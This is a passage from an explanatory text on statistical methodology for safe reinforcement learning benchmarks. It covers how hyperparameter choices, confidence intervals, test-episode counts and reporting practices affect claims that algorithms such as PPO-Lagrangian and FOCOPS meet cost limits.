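The CRAX results in the table use PPO settings taken from Brax, an earlier simulator, where they had been chosen for robots that walk without constraints. They include a clip of 0.3, which allows larger updates than the usual 0.2. Tomilin and colleagues tested other values on three tasks, with three seeds each and 300 million steps. The table shows returns on level 1 of Point Push, with costs in brackets.

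| Method | Clip 0.3 | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 (24.6) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| PPO with PID control | 31.4 (25.2) | 81.4 (25.1) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 82.1 (25.9) |
| FOCOPS, which has no clip | 50.3 (24.2) | 50.3 (24.2) |

With a clip of 0.3, FOCOPS is far ahead, and it won all three levels of Point Push in the main results. With a clip of 0.1, all three PPO-based methods overtake it. Half of FOCOPS's six wins therefore came on a task where a default setting held back its competitors, although FOCOPS can also improve with tuning and reached 71.2 in a separate 500-million-step test of one of its own settings. With a clip of 0.1, only PPO-Lagrangian has a cost below the limit of 25, so it would win under the CRAX rule, although P3O has a slightly higher return.

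Giving every method the same settings can therefore favour some methods over others. Raising the bonus for random behaviour from 0.005 to 0.02 lifted the three PPO-based methods to between 70 and 75 on Point Push and lowered FOCOPS to 29. *Safety First*, a student project by Bradie, Haas and colleagues, found a similar effect with batch size when a car had to reach goals under a cost limit of 100. The Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO both returned less than 5 with about 1,000 steps per update. With 20,000 steps and about the same total training, Lagrangian PPO returned 10 and Lagrangian TRPO returned between 10 and 25.

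In CRAX, tuning changed return much more than cost. PPO-Lagrangian, PID control and FOCOPS kept cost within about 1.5 of the limit in nearly all tests on Point Goal and Point Push, because their multipliers compensate for changes in the other settings. Sauté's budget method has no such correction. Its cost was between 84 and 102 with one value of the budget's discount and at most 12 with another, but the second value gave negative returns on two of three tasks.

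Some differences between results in CRAX remain hard to explain. On level 1 of the robot-arm task, P3O's return was 31 in a tuning test with three seeds and 99 in the main results with ten, although the listed settings and the number of steps were the same. Sauté's method had a return of 25 in the tuning test and 177 in the main results, where this was its only win. The other three methods in the tuning test also scored lower than in the main results, so chance may not be the only reason.

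Omi and colleagues compared how much variation settings and seeds caused in 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Settings caused more in 92% of them, but among the best quarter of settings, the two were about equal. A researcher who compares untuned algorithms with many seeds may therefore get a precise measurement that reflects the choice of settings more than the difference between the algorithms.

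### Deciding whether a limit holds

CRAX and many other benchmarks compare the average cost with the limit and report only whether the algorithm meets it. Reporting an interval for the average cost also shows when the result is inconclusive. If the whole interval is below the limit, the algorithm meets the limit on average, and if the whole interval is above, it doesn't. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive.

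In Spoor and colleagues' experiments on PointGoal1, a fixed multiplier and gradient updates both had an average cost of 25.5 against a limit of 25, so both counted as violations. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.82 for the fixed multiplier and 0.56 for gradient updates. With ten seeds, a standard 95% confidence interval extends 0.72 standard deviations either side of the mean. The interval for the fixed multiplier is 24.2 to 26.8, so it may well meet the limit. The interval for gradient updates is 25.1 to 25.9, so its average cost is too high, though only slightly.

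Results below the limit need the same check. On the hopping robot, gradient updates had an average cost of 24.5 and counted as feasible, but the interval runs from 20 to 29. Of all 32 results for gradient and PID updates, six are clear successes by this test, five are clear violations and 21 are undecided. The intervals assume that costs are roughly normally distributed across seeds, so borderline cases could change under another method.

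An algorithm that meets the limit on average can still produce policies that exceed it. For example, if the limit is 25, and nine seeds have a cost of 20 and the tenth has a cost of 65, the average is 24.5. Spoor and colleagues make the same point about their own results, and ask whether users should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. Anyone who plans to use a particular policy should test it over many episodes, because averages over seeds describe the algorithm rather than that policy.

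The number of episodes needed depends on how much the cost varies. Policy A from the earlier comparison, with one bad episode in ten, has a true mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 60. After 128 episodes, the interval extends about 10 to either side, which is too wide to show that the mean is below 25. Narrowing it to 5 on either side takes about 550 episodes.

Rare violations require more test episodes. If a policy violates a constraint in a fraction p of episodes, the probability of seeing no violations in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate. For n = 128 the bound is 2.3%, so a policy with no violations in 128 test episodes could still violate the constraint in one episode out of 43. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes with no violations, or about 4,700 with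 one.

In CRAX, 3,000 test episodes of 1,000 steps each add less than 1% to the number of training steps, so there is little reason to stop at 128 episodes in simulation. On a real robot, 3,000 one-minute episodes take 50 hours, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. A proof can replace some of this testing if the robot's behaviour is known exactly. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) guarantees safety at every step for simulated robots with up to ten state dimensions. The guarantee requires a known model of how the robot moves, which model-free methods don't need.

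### Rules for a fair comparison

Every method, including the older ones, should get the same tuning budget. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) recommends this, and recommends that researchers publish the budget, the range of settings they searched and how they chose among them. In Omi and colleagues' robot-control experiments, testing 25 to 50 settings brought most of the improvement in scores, though the ranking of algorithms took longer to stabilise. Testing eight methods with 25 settings each and three seeds per setting requires at least 600 runs per task. These would take about five and a half days at 13 minutes each, the time PPO needs for a full run on CRAX's robot-arm task, or nearly six months at Safety-Gymnasium's top speed of 20,000 steps per second.

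Researchers also need to keep tuning separate from testing, because the setting that scores best out of many owes part of its score to luck. Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO with one seed on a pendulum task where lower scores are better. The best settings from one automatic tuning tool scored 71 on that seed and 341 on new seeds. With random search, tuning on three seeds instead of one improved the score on new seeds from 137 to 99, but using five or ten seeds brought no further gain.

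Cost limits make this problem worse. Suppose 20 settings all have a true cost of 26, and each measurement has a standard error of 1.5. Each setting then has a 25% chance of appearing to meet a limit of 25, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If researchers choose among the settings that appear feasible and report the same measurements, they will almost certainly report that a setting meets the limit when none does. Measuring the chosen setting again with new seeds would usually show a cost above the limit.

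Running an algorithm with new seeds doesn't test whether its settings work on other tasks. To claim that it works without further tuning, researchers need to test it on tasks that weren't used to choose its settings. In CRAX, for example, they could tune on three tasks and test on the other five. Tuning separately for each task is also legitimate, since good settings often transfer poorly, but the results then describe the algorithm together with its tuning. If training happens on real hardware, the total harm should include the harm from every tuning run. If 25 tuning runs are each as harmful as the final run, the total is 26 times the harm of the final run alone.

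Reported costs should come from new test episodes with a fixed policy. Spoor and colleagues instead average over the last 5% of training, which covers almost 90 successive policies. The Lagrangian learner from the earlier example, whose policies alternate between costs of 0 and 50, would average 25 by this measure and appear to meet its cost limit exactly. In the main text, Tomilin and colleagues describe their results as averages over test episodes, but in an appendix they describe them as sums from training episodes, so it isn't clear which the tables contain.

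Researchers should calculate uncertainty across seeds, because a thousand episodes from one policy don't show how another training run would turn out. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends bootstrap intervals by default, which researchers compute by repeatedly resampling their results. But resampling three runs only repeats those three values, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reports that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow. Large tables also need stricter intervals. The CRAX results contain 192 separate verdicts, and if each used a 95% interval, about ten intervals would miss the true value by chance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a correction for such cases. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons, so 24 comparisons would each use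 a 99.8% interval.

The interquartile mean, a popular summary that Omi and colleagues use for returns, leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results so that a few extreme values don't dominate. This makes it unsuitable for cost. For the ten seeds above, it would give a cost of 20 and leave out the run with a cost of 65, which matters most for safety. Jordan and colleagues prefer the ordinary mean for judging whether an algorithm works reliably.

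Finally, researchers should report every run they started, including those that crashed or learned nothing. Leaving out failures makes an algorithm look better than it is, but averaging them in can hide violations, just as averaging over episodes did for policy D. Suppose two of ten runs produce a robot that stands still, with zero return and zero cost, and the other eight each have a return of 30 and a cost of 30. Both averages are 24, so the algorithm appears to meet a cost limit of 25. A list or plot of return and cost for each seed would show that eight runs exceed the limit.
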